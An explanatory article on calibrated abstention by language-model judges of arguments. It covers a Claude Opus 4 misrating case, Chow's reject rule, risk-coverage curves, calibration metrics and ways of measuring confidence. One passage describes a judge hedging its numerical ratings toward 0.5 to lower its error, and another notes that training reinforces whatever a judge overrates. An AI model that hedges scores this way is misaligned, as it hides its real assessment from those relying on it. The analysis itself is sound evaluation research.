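# Calibrated abstention in automated judges of arguments

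## What an automated judge of arguments does and what it means to abstain

An automated judge is a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) that rates a piece of reasoning without access to the correct verdict. This might be a mathematical proof, an answer to a medical question or an objection to a philosophical claim. The main attraction is that it saves experts' time. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short objection. But a judge, like a human referee, will meet items that it cannot assess reliably, and it would do better to abstain on those by withholding its verdict. Abstention is calibrated when it tracks the judge's actual chance of being wrong.

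The judge receives the item, any context, and instructions, often with a rubric that defines each score. It returns a score, a pass/fail verdict, or a ranking, usually with written reasons. Some graders also receive a model solution. The grader in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) needs both a marking scheme and a reference proof, and the paper concedes that reviewers of new theorems have neither. Results from such graders are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would work without these aids. References also do not always help. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports benefits from reference answers, but *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, left the reference solution out of its grader because including it made the grades slightly worse.

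Grading is probably the most common use of automated judges. Of the 49 studies covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used the judge only to score or compare outputs, 9 made it one component of a system of several models, and 3 used its ratings as a training reward. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges do as well as the most advanced models on pass/fail agreement, at 1–10% of the cost.

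Judges also filter data. In *DKL* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to language models, a judge scored question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those that scored 10. This cut one set from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had marked as ill-formed, but the judge had given the rest a 10.

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained to increase its reward, which here is the judge's score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a method that samples eight responses to each query and rewards each one relative to the others. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. A judge's error can do more harm in training than in grading alone, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

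A newer use is to help with research on questions that no experiment or proof can settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which one model writes a new argument against a position and a second model rates it, using a few expert-rated arguments as a guide.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

A case from the 2025 dataset shows what can go wrong. It concerns the "is/ought gap", the thesis, usually credited to David Hume, that no moral conclusion follows validly from premises that are not moral. One text in the dataset offers this counterexample, lightly paraphrased:

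1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise is about what someone believes, and the second is about how accurate her beliefs are. Both premises look purely descriptive, but the conclusion is moral and follows from them.

According to Critique 1 in the dataset, the argument is valid but "Premise 1 already contains an 'ought'". This objection fails because the word "ought" occurs in the premise only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. One could check the premise by asking her, and the answer would be the same whatever Bertie ought to do. Brown (2015) gives a simpler example in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*. The sentence "Either lying is wrong or lying is not wrong" contains a moral word but is not a moral claim.

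Three experts rated Critique 1 on several dimensions, each from 0 to 1. So did Claude Opus 4, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025.

| Dimension | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality (does it attack something the argument needs?) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength (does the attack succeed?) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness (are its claims true?) | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
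| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 correctly described Premise 1 as a statement about what someone believes, and correctly stated that the critique would be fatal if that premise contained an "ought". Under "strength", it also correctly noted that the content of the belief is an ought-statement, but wrongly concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". A premise can report a belief without endorsing it. Opus 4 repeated the mistake in the section on correctness, where it marked the critique's claim as true because "the belief described contains an ought-statement", which is not what the critique claims.

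Opus 4 expressed no doubt in its answer. It called the supposed error a "well-known fallacy" and the critique "devastating". Under the experts' rubric, when raters cannot tell whether a claim is correct, the correctness score should equal their credence in it (the probability they assign to its being true). Opus 4 could therefore have expressed doubt with a lower score, but it entered 1.0.

Cooper and colleagues chose one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, though they consider this kind of mistake, a wrong conclusion reached without much thought, fairly typical. They found that worked examples in the prompt can get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. By August 2026 they were also reporting that models' scores on an index built mostly from judging tasks of this type had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The case is therefore weak evidence about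 how often current judges fail this way.

The expert scores also have a problem. The experts gave between 0.95 and 1.00 to a rival objection, Critique 3, which locates the hidden "ought" in Premise 2. On Brown's account, that is not quite right. Brown holds that premises can be moral jointly even when none is moral alone, just as "You are either a genius or an idiot" and "You are no genius" are insulting only together. Brown also defends the principle that any sentence that implies a moral sentence is itself moral. "Aunt Dahlia has no beliefs" is not a moral sentence, but it trivially implies that all her beliefs are true. By Brown's principle, then, Premise 2 is not moral alone, and the moral content enters only when the two premises combine. Critique 3 would still be right that the argument fails to bridge the gap, and none of this supports Critique 1.

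### The vocabulary of abstention

A *verdict* is the judge's rating of one item, or its yes-or-no decision on it. To call a rating right or wrong, we need a rule, such as "within 0.2 of the experts' average". Opus 4 gave Critique 1 a 0.9, and the experts' average was about 0.02, so its verdict was wrong under any sensible rule.

*Confidence* is a number from 0 to 1 giving the probability that the verdict is right. It is separate from the rating, so a judge could rate a critique at 0.02 with a confidence of 0.95. Opus 4's 0.9 was a rating, meaning that the critique almost completely refutes the argument. Its answer included no overall confidence figure.

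A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts given with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is measured over many verdicts, so one confident error cannot show that a judge is badly calibrated. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates two classes. The score can be the judge's confidence, used to separate right verdicts from wrong ones, or its rating, used to separate sound items from unsound ones. A judge that is right on 70% of items and always reports 0.7 confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not discriminate between right and wrong verdicts and so cannot help decide which ones to withhold.

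*Abstention* is withholding a verdict because confidence is too low, however the judge words it. The *threshold* is the confidence below which the judge abstains. *Coverage* is the share of items on which it gives a verdict, and *selective error* is the error rate among those verdicts. Suppose a judge receives 200 critiques, abstains on 50, and gets 15 of the other 150 wrong. Its coverage is 75% and its selective error is 10%. A *calibration set* is a set of items with trusted labels, which is needed to fit the confidence numbers or choose the threshold. The Aunt Dahlia critiques, with their expert ratings, could be part of one. *Escalation* is passing an item on which the judge abstains to a person, a stronger model or another check.

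A *blind spot* is a class of items on which the judge errs while its confidence stays high. If Opus 4 regularly mistook reports of moral beliefs for moral claims, that would be a blind spot, though a single case can only suggest it. A *conceptual question* is one with no accessible correct answer and no agreed method, but on which arguments still help. A plausible example is whether any "ought" follows from an "is". It is much easier to settle whether Critique 1 defeats this particular argument, which is why Cooper and colleagues rate arguments rather than conclusions.

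### Four reasons for not knowing

The judge may lack information it needs. For example, a critique might rest on an empirical claim that the judge cannot check, or a proof might cite a lemma without including it. The remedy in such cases is to find the missing information.

The item may be ambiguous, with the critique succeeding on one reading of the argument and failing on another. Asking the writer would help. When that isn't possible, a judge can follow a convention instead. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, for example, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

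The question may have no settled answer, as when an argument depends on the existence of God and the critique simply denies it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of when models decline to answer, distinguishes this from missing information. Adding the missing details makes an underspecified question answerable, but no amount of detail does the same for a question whose answer is unknown.

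Or the judge may lack the competence. Everything it needs is on the page and a better reader would see the answer.

Benchmarks have concentrated on defects in the question or its materials. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their data into six scenarios, including false premises, outdated information and subjective questions. *RefusalBench* (2025) separates ambiguity, contradiction, missing information and false premises, among others. Neither has a category for questions that are too hard for the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions that lack a unique answer as posed from questions that have one that the model cannot work out. The 18 leading models it tested struggled to tell the two apart, and more accurate models were not consistently better at it.

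*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 650 cases to test which explanation for uncertainty models prefer. In the "ability" cases, a model had failed even with the right documents. In the "document" cases, it had succeeded with the full documents but failed once the researchers removed some. In the rest, the query was ambiguous. The tested models then had to choose a remedy, which was to retrieve more documents, ask the user, or reason step by step. GPT-4o picked the right remedy for 76% of the ambiguous queries but only 20% of the ability cases. For Llama-3-70B the figures were 97% and 2%. Both models are old, and they were answering questions rather than judging arguments. Still, their bias matters for the Aunt Dahlia case, because they rarely gave lack of competence as the reason, and that was the only accurate reason Opus 4 could have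 given for abstaining. Critique 1 was clear (all three experts gave it 1.00 for clarity), the text was complete, and the experts nearly agreed.

### Refusal and hedging

A model may also decline because a request looks harmful or breaks a policy. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, includes it, along with declining because the query is unanswerable or the system's confidence is too low. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude it. The narrower usage works better for a judge, because a safety refusal doesn't indicate whether the verdict would have been right. For example, a judge might decline to rate an argument about biological weapons that it could easily assess.

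The two behaviours do seem to share some internal mechanisms. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared models' internal activity during both and found a common core, with features specific to each type emerging sharply in the final layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) added ambiguous queries to the comparison and also found partial overlap. Training a judge to abstain more might well make it refuse more on safety grounds too, which is a reason to count the two separately.

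Hedging differs from abstention because the judge still gives a verdict. If Opus 4 had added that some philosophers might disagree, its verdict would still have been 0.9, and the remark would have applied equally well to every other critique in the dataset. Wen and colleagues treat hedged verdicts as partial abstention, and Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats as abstention. That is reasonable for a chat assistant, whose user reads the caveat, but a data filter or training run uses only the number.

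A judge can also hedge when it gives numerical ratings. Suppose the experts' ratings are all 0 or 1 and a judge picks the right side 80% of the time. Cooper and colleagues point out that this judge gets a lower mean squared error (the average squared gap between its ratings and the experts') by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1. The error falls from 0.20 to about 0.16. A weak judge may do best by rating almost everything 0.5. But on Cooper and colleagues' rubric, an overall score of 0.5 means that the critique poses a significant problem for the argument, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the judge reached that assessment or was hedging.

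### Doubt and undetected error

The central difficulty is that abstention depends on doubt the judge can register, and some errors produce none. Registered doubt may appear as a low probability on the chosen answer, verdicts that change from run to run, or hesitation in the written reasoning, but it may still not reach the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but rarely ask for clarification on their own, and Kirichenko and colleagues saw models give definitive answers after reasoning that had expressed uncertainty. Those are failures of reporting, and better prompts, thresholds or training could in principle fix them. The Aunt Dahlia error looks harder to fix. Repeated runs might have turned up some disagreement, but the written answer shows no doubt. The confusion that produced the wrong rating also made the rating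 look correct when Opus 4 went over the critique's claims. A confidence threshold stops only low-confidence errors, so it will miss any mistake the judge makes with as much confidence as its sound verdicts.

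## When abstaining beats giving a verdict

Whether a judge should abstain depends on how likely its verdict is to be right, and on how much worse a wrong verdict is than none. Suppose a right verdict scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong verdict −c, where the user sets c to reflect the harm an error would do. If a verdict has probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c.

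An abstention scores 0 for certain, so the judge should answer only when p(1 + c) − c is above 0, that is, when

p > c/(1 + c).

In betting terms, the odds that the verdict is right must be better than c to 1.

At c = 0 the threshold is 0. An error carries no penalty, so the judge should always answer, even when guessing. The same is true of any test that reports plain accuracy, since wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. At c = 1 the threshold is 0.5, which makes no difference to a yes-or-no verdict, because a judge that gave its own "yes" less than a 50% chance of being right would do better to answer "no" than to abstain. At c = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and at c = 9 it is 0.9, because one error then cancels the points from nine right verdicts. For a rough ranking of critiques, c = 1 might be enough, but errors do more harm when someone trains a model on the verdicts, which is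 a reason to set c higher.

In practice an abstention is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth a, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 0.75 when a is 0. If an escalated item goes to an expert who always gets it right, but 0.2 is deducted for the expert's time, a is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 0.95. If nobody picks the item up and 0.2 is deducted for the missing verdict, a is −0.2 and the threshold falls to 0.7.

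### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the general rule in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks. Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints that paper and its 1970 sequel. Chow's machine computes the probability of each possible character given the signal, picks the most probable one, and rejects the character if even that probability is too low. A correct reading costs W_c, a rejection W_r and an error W_e, with W_c < W_r < W_e. In the notation of 1970, the machine should accept its best guess when the probability is at least 1 − t, where

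t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c).

The 1957 paper gives the same threshold in different notation. Its rule matches the one above if a right verdict has a loss of −1, an abstention 0 and an error c. Then t = 1/(1 + c), and 1 − t = c/(1 + c).

If a correct answer carries a penalty of 0 and an error a penalty of 1, guessing at random between two classes carries an average penalty of 0.5. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that abstaining is therefore useful only if its penalty is below 0.5.

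Chow also allowed some errors to count more than others, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Suppose that, for a judge of arguments, passing an unsound argument is nine times as bad as failing a sound one. The judge should then pass an argument if the probability that it is sound is above 0.9, fail it if that probability is below 0.5, and abstain in between.

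The rule doesn't need very precise probabilities, but the estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. A language model's confidence is always an estimate, so c/(1 + c) is the right threshold only if the judge's probabilities are accurate. Otherwise, the threshold has to come from labelled data.

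### Two calibrated judges

Accurate numbers are not enough either. Imagine two judges that rate the same 1,000 critiques, and suppose each gets 800 right. Judge A reports 0.80 confidence every time. Judge B reports 0.95 on 700 of the critiques, where it gets 665 right, and 0.45 on the other 300, where it gets 135 right. (B's verdicts have to be ratings on a scale. On a yes-or-no question, a judge with 0.45 confidence should switch sides.)

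Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.9, A answers nothing, while B answers 70% of the items and makes 35 errors, a selective error of 5%. The table gives each judge's total score when it follows the c/(1 + c) rule.

| Penalty c | Threshold | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 600 | 630 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 560 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 350 |

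When errors carry no penalty, the judges are equally good. As the penalty grows, B gains more from being able to tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. Knowing its overall accuracy still lets A avoid the score of −1,000 it would get by answering everything at c = 9.

Recalibration can't fix A, because any formula that changes 0.80 gives all 1,000 scores the same new value. It can repair a judge that orders its verdicts well but assigns them the wrong confidence levels. Suppose a third judge gives the same verdicts as B but reports 0.99 where B reports 0.95, and 0.92 where B reports 0.45. This judge is badly overconfident and would answer everything at a threshold of 0.9, but relabelling its two confidence levels as 0.95 and 0.45 would make it identical to B.

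*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same point more generally. Common recalibration methods are monotone, meaning they stretch or squeeze the confidence scale without reordering the items, so they do little to improve the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. In the paper's experiments on vision and language benchmarks, only calibrators that also used features of the input substantially improved the ordering.

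### The risk-coverage curve

The comparison between A and B used one threshold at a time, but a *risk-coverage curve* shows the results for all thresholds. It plots the selective error at each level of coverage as verdicts are accepted from most to least confident. B's curve stays at 5% until coverage reaches 70%, then climbs to 20% at full coverage. A's verdicts all have the same confidence, so if ties are broken at random, A's curve is flat at 20%.

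The curve can be used to find the error at a given coverage or the coverage at a given error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method that takes a target error and searches for the highest coverage that meets it. For B, a 5% target gives 70% coverage, and no threshold meets a 2% target.

Rabanser and Papernot compare a real curve with that of an imaginary oracle that gives the same verdicts but accepts every right one before any wrong one. With 800 right verdicts out of 1,000, the oracle makes no errors up to 80% coverage, so at 70% coverage B falls short of it by 5 percentage points. Such a gap can come from bad ordering, a model too weak for the task, a small sample, test items that differ from the ones used in development, or correct labels that are partly unpredictable from the item, as they may be when experts disagree. If labels are partly unpredictable,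 even the best possible ordering will fall short of the oracle.

Chow's 1970 paper plotted a similar curve, with errors as a share of all items, and proved that Chow's threshold t is the rate at which rejections remove errors. Rejecting more items therefore brings diminishing returns. Each verdict B withholds from its 0.45 group avoids 0.55 errors on average. Once B has withheld all 300 verdicts in that group, each further abstention avoids only 0.05 errors on average, so B has to withhold about 20 verdicts to prevent one error.

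The same paper shows that if a judge's probabilities are exact, its error rate can be calculated without checking any answers. B's average confidence on the items it answers is 0.95, so if its probabilities are exact, its selective error must be 5%. Chow suggested this as a way to avoid the expense of finding errors by hand, and expert ratings of arguments are expensive too. But a judge that reported 0.99 for everything would have an estimated error rate of 1% whatever its verdicts were. It is safer to follow Chow's other suggestion, which was to compare the predicted curve with an observed one and treat any mismatch as evidence against the model.

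Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes as a standard way to compare models. A lower area is better. A's is 0.20, B's is about 0.075 and the oracle's is about 0.02. One problem with this measure, which Rabanser and Papernot trace through several earlier papers, is that it favours models that are already accurate. A judge that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has an area of 0.05, which beats B. It may well be the better judge to use, but its confidence, like A's, doesn't help anyone decide which verdicts to accept.

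The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination separately. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A gets 0.5, the same as chance, and B gets about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on accuracy the way selective error does, so the judge with the higher AUROC may not have the lower selective error.

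### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. It groups verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and measures the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. A and B both achieve an ECE of 0, the best possible. The most serious weakness of ECE for abstention is that it cannot distinguish a judge that gives doubtful verdicts lower confidence from one that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every verdict.

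Choosing a confidence measure by ECE can mean choosing one that is no use for abstention. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had language models pick the better of two chatbot responses and compared several confidence measures, including a number the judge stated when asked and the average of the judge's probabilities with the responses in both orders. For the model Qwen2.5-14B on the benchmark MT-Bench, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.114 against 0.174, but its AUROC was 0.450, slightly worse than chance, against 0.777 for the two-order average. Across four models and three benchmarks, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but its AUROC was never above 0.502. These figures may not carry over to current judges of arguments, because the models date from 2024 and the correct answer was whichever response people had preferred.

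Binning can also make ECE misleading. Suppose half the verdicts in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. The bin's average confidence equals its accuracy, so it adds nothing to the ECE, even though the more confident verdicts are right less often. Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge has ten verdicts at 0.8 in a bin, the share it gets right will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, just by chance. ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so these differences don't cancel out across bins, and a good judge can look badly calibrated when tested on only a few dozen expert-rated arguments.

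ECE also doesn't show which items the errors fall on. All 35 of B's confident errors could be on one kind of argument, such as Aunt Dahlia's, and B would still be perfectly calibrated over the 700 items.

The *Brier score* avoids the bins. For each verdict, let q be the reported confidence, and let y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², so lower is better. To see why it rewards honest probabilities, suppose the judge's real probability of being right is p. Its expected score for reporting q is

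p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when q = p. So any report other than the honest one worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from p. With p = 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16 and reporting 1 gives 0.20.

Some plausible scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, the expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p). For any p above 0.5, this falls as q rises, so the judge would do best to report 1 even when it is uncertain.

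This same incentive leads a judge to hedge its ratings, which is unwelcome. But it is desirable when the judge reports confidence separately, which is why the Brier score is a natural part of training rewards.

The Brier score separates the two judges that ECE cannot, giving A 0.16 and B about 0.11. Like the area under the risk-coverage curve, though, it mixes accuracy with the quality of the confidence. A judge that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 scores about 0.05, which is better than either, even though it gives every verdict the same confidence. The proof shows only that a judge gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. If Opus 4 had really estimated a 0.95 probability that its verdict about Critique 1 was right, reporting 0.95 would have given it the best expected score, but it would still have been penalised heavily.

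### Two theories of learning with "I don't know"

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known. Two theories of machine learning don't use these probabilities, and address whether a learner can avoid all errors if it is allowed to decline to answer.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a framework, KWIK, for agents that explore an unfamiliar environment and need to recognise what they haven't learned yet. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. Items arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each item the learner either predicts the answer or says "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise. A single inaccurate prediction makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a small limit. The number of "I don't know"s must also have a fixed bound, since otherwise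 the learner could give that answer forever.

One of their examples is a bar with one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who is who. With 10 regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. The owner keeps a list of the pairs that fit what has happened so far and makes a prediction when every pair on the list leads to the same prediction. Otherwise, the owner admits not knowing and waits to see what happens. Each evening spent waiting rules out at least one pair, so this can happen at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

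Forbidding errors can force a learner to abstain very often. Some rules require several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold at once. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can find such a rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, by guessing "false" when unsure. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows exponentially with n. Noise also increases the number of observations needed. To estimate one unknown probability to within 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure, Li and colleagues' method takes about 185 observations. If that probability were the share of experts who would accept a particular critique, the method would need about 185 independent ratings of that critique, whereas Critique 1 had three.

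El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, consider a learner that gets all its labelled examples at the start and no feedback later. They call it *perfect learning* when the resulting classifier is certain never to err on the items it accepts. Like the bar owner, the learner keeps every rule that fits the examples and answers only where all of them agree. The true rule is among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with zero errors can have higher coverage. If the set of possible rules is finite, the share of items withheld shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. This guarantee does not extend to infinite sets. Even when each rule is just a straight line between two classes, some distributions of items force the learner to abstain on everything, though it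 can abstain much less on some more ordinary distributions.

A judge that abstains when its candidate rules disagree can fail to abstain when it should if the true rule is not among them. Suppose a judge is learning to recognise moral premises, and two rules fit its examples. One counts a premise as moral if it contains a moral word, and the other only if it makes a moral claim. The rules disagree about "Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", so the judge rightly abstains. If the set lacked the second rule, which is the true one, the judge would call the premise moral.

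For arguments in general, nobody can write down a set of rules that is sure to contain the true standard of soundness. Widening the set makes it more likely to include that standard, but also adds rules that disagree, so coverage falls. Li and colleagues list the case where the true rule lies outside the set as an open problem. *Agnostic Selective Classification*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, addresses this case and also drops the assumption of noise-free labels. Its guarantee is weaker, in that the learner only matches the best rule in the set on the items it accepts, and even that strategy faces computational barriers. The guarantee is of little use if the best rule in the set looks for moral words.

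Both theories also need labels that a judge of arguments may never get. Even experts' labels can be wrong, as those for Critique 3 may be, and a strategy that discards every rule that disagrees with a label could discard the true rule because of one wrong label. On a conceptual question, there may be no correct answer to observe after the judge says "I don't know". El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee of coverage also assumes that new items come from the same source as the examples, which is doubtful when one model writes new arguments for another to rate. KWIK allows an adversary to choose the items, but it relies on feedback to do so.

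Some narrow tasks come close to meeting these demands. One is deciding whether a short argument is valid in propositional logic, where the standard is known and a truth table gives the correct label. But a simple program can check such an argument, so no judge is needed.

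## How a judge's confidence is measured

A language model's verdict does not come with a confidence figure, so researchers derive one from the probability the model gives to the word that states the verdict, a number it writes when asked how confident it is, how often it reaches the same verdict over repeated runs, or its internal activity. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same verdict.

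### Self-assessed correctness

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked whether models can assess their own answers, and most later methods build on their work. They used Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models' probabilities for the option letters were well calibrated across a wide range of tests.

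The researchers then had a model answer an open question and asked it whether its answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 0.5, but with 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before it assessed one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code.

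They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be right. Each model answered every training question 30 times and learned to predict the share it got right. After training only on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion task.

Even then, replacing one lettered option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, because the models tended not to choose that option even when it was right. Models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless also appeared badly calibrated, though temperature scaling, a correction that adjusts a single number, fixed most of the problem.

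A judge's rating is much like P(True) applied to someone else's reasoning. If a judge gives "this argument is sound" a probability of 0.3, its verdict is "unsound" with a confidence of 0.7. But most judges now write out their reasoning before the verdict, and many run behind interfaces that hide token probabilities, both of which make the 2022 method harder to use.

### The probability of the verdict token

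The judge reads the item, writes its reasoning and reaches the point where the verdict comes next. There it computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token. If the logits for verdicts A and B are l_A and l_B, the probability of A is

e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)),

and the judge's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. With logits of 4 and 2, for example, it is 0.88. This costs almost nothing, because the judge computes the logits anyway.

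A judge's reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the verdict's probability is measured. A judge that has just called a critique "devastating" would contradict itself by giving it a low rating, so the probability of a high rating will be close to 1 even if the reasoning was bad. In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked claims against source documents and replied in JSON. On three public benchmarks, at least 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999, and their AUROCs were 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. For three Qwen3.5 models, the probability tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

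Token probability did better on the researchers' own data, from the job site Indeed. Its AUROC was 0.91 on the task of checking whether a text contained an attribution. But GPT-4.1-mini got 98.7% of those roughly 476 items right, so this figure depends on about six errors.

Token probabilities aren't available for many judges. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did not return them, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was switched on.

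"Decision models" bring back something like the 2022 format. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. It writes no text and gives a probability for each allowed answer, though TypeSafe hasn't published how it computes them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested Jev on RewardBench, which consists mostly of fairly easy comparisons between chatbot responses, and on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench and 0.75 on JudgeBench. Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with 12 dollars for GPT-6 Astra, but it got only 79% of the JudgeBench pairs right, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 93%. It fell furthest behind on logic puzzles, mathematics and code, where a judge has to work out the answer.

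Probabilities over a list of options aren't automatically calibrated either. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that the small open model Gemma-4-E4B gave its top option an average probability of 0.94 but was right only 73% of the time. The wording of the question also affects the probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Jev "is it A?" and "is it B?" separately, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.045 on average. A threshold chosen for one wording may therefore be slightly wrong for another.

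### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, which a program then extracts. If the judge answers in words, such as "fairly sure", someone has to decide what number they stand for. This method works with any model and adds only a few tokens. However, the model generates the number as text, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. Developers can train models to state numbers that match their accuracy more closely, but that leaves open what the trained numbers measure.

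*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench and found that most were overconfident. GPT-4o was right on 50% of the pairs, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. GPT-4.1 was right on 63%, with an ECE of 0.26. The best-calibrated model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77% and still had an ECE of 0.12.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that the scoring required more than one correct pick per pair. GPT-4.1 also did better in Li and colleagues' tests, which scored one pick per pair, getting 72% of 350 JudgeBench pairs right. Stricter scoring would make a model look overconfident even if its confidence in each pick was accurate.

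A judge's stated confidence can be too high and still be useful for ranking its verdicts. GPT-4.1 gave a confidence within 0.1 of either end of the scale on 38% of the pairs, and it was right on 83% of those, compared with 63% of all pairs.

Tian and colleagues propose a "fuser", a model that reads the other judges' picks, confidence numbers and reasons before giving its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86%, compared with 80% for a majority vote among the judges, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06, compared with 0.11. With GPT-4o as the fuser, accuracy was still only 50%, so the method depends on a fuser that can tell good reasons from bad ones.

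Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones do much better. Li and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra state a probability for each possible verdict, and these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 on JudgeBench. The model still gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on a quarter of its roughly 24 errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 68% of its errors.

Stated confidence seems much less reliable when none of the answers is right. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used a legal test in which the model reads a passage that cites a case and picks which of five statements gives the case's holding (the point of law the court decided). Demir then altered the test by adding a "none of these" option to every item and, in about 31% of the items, replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

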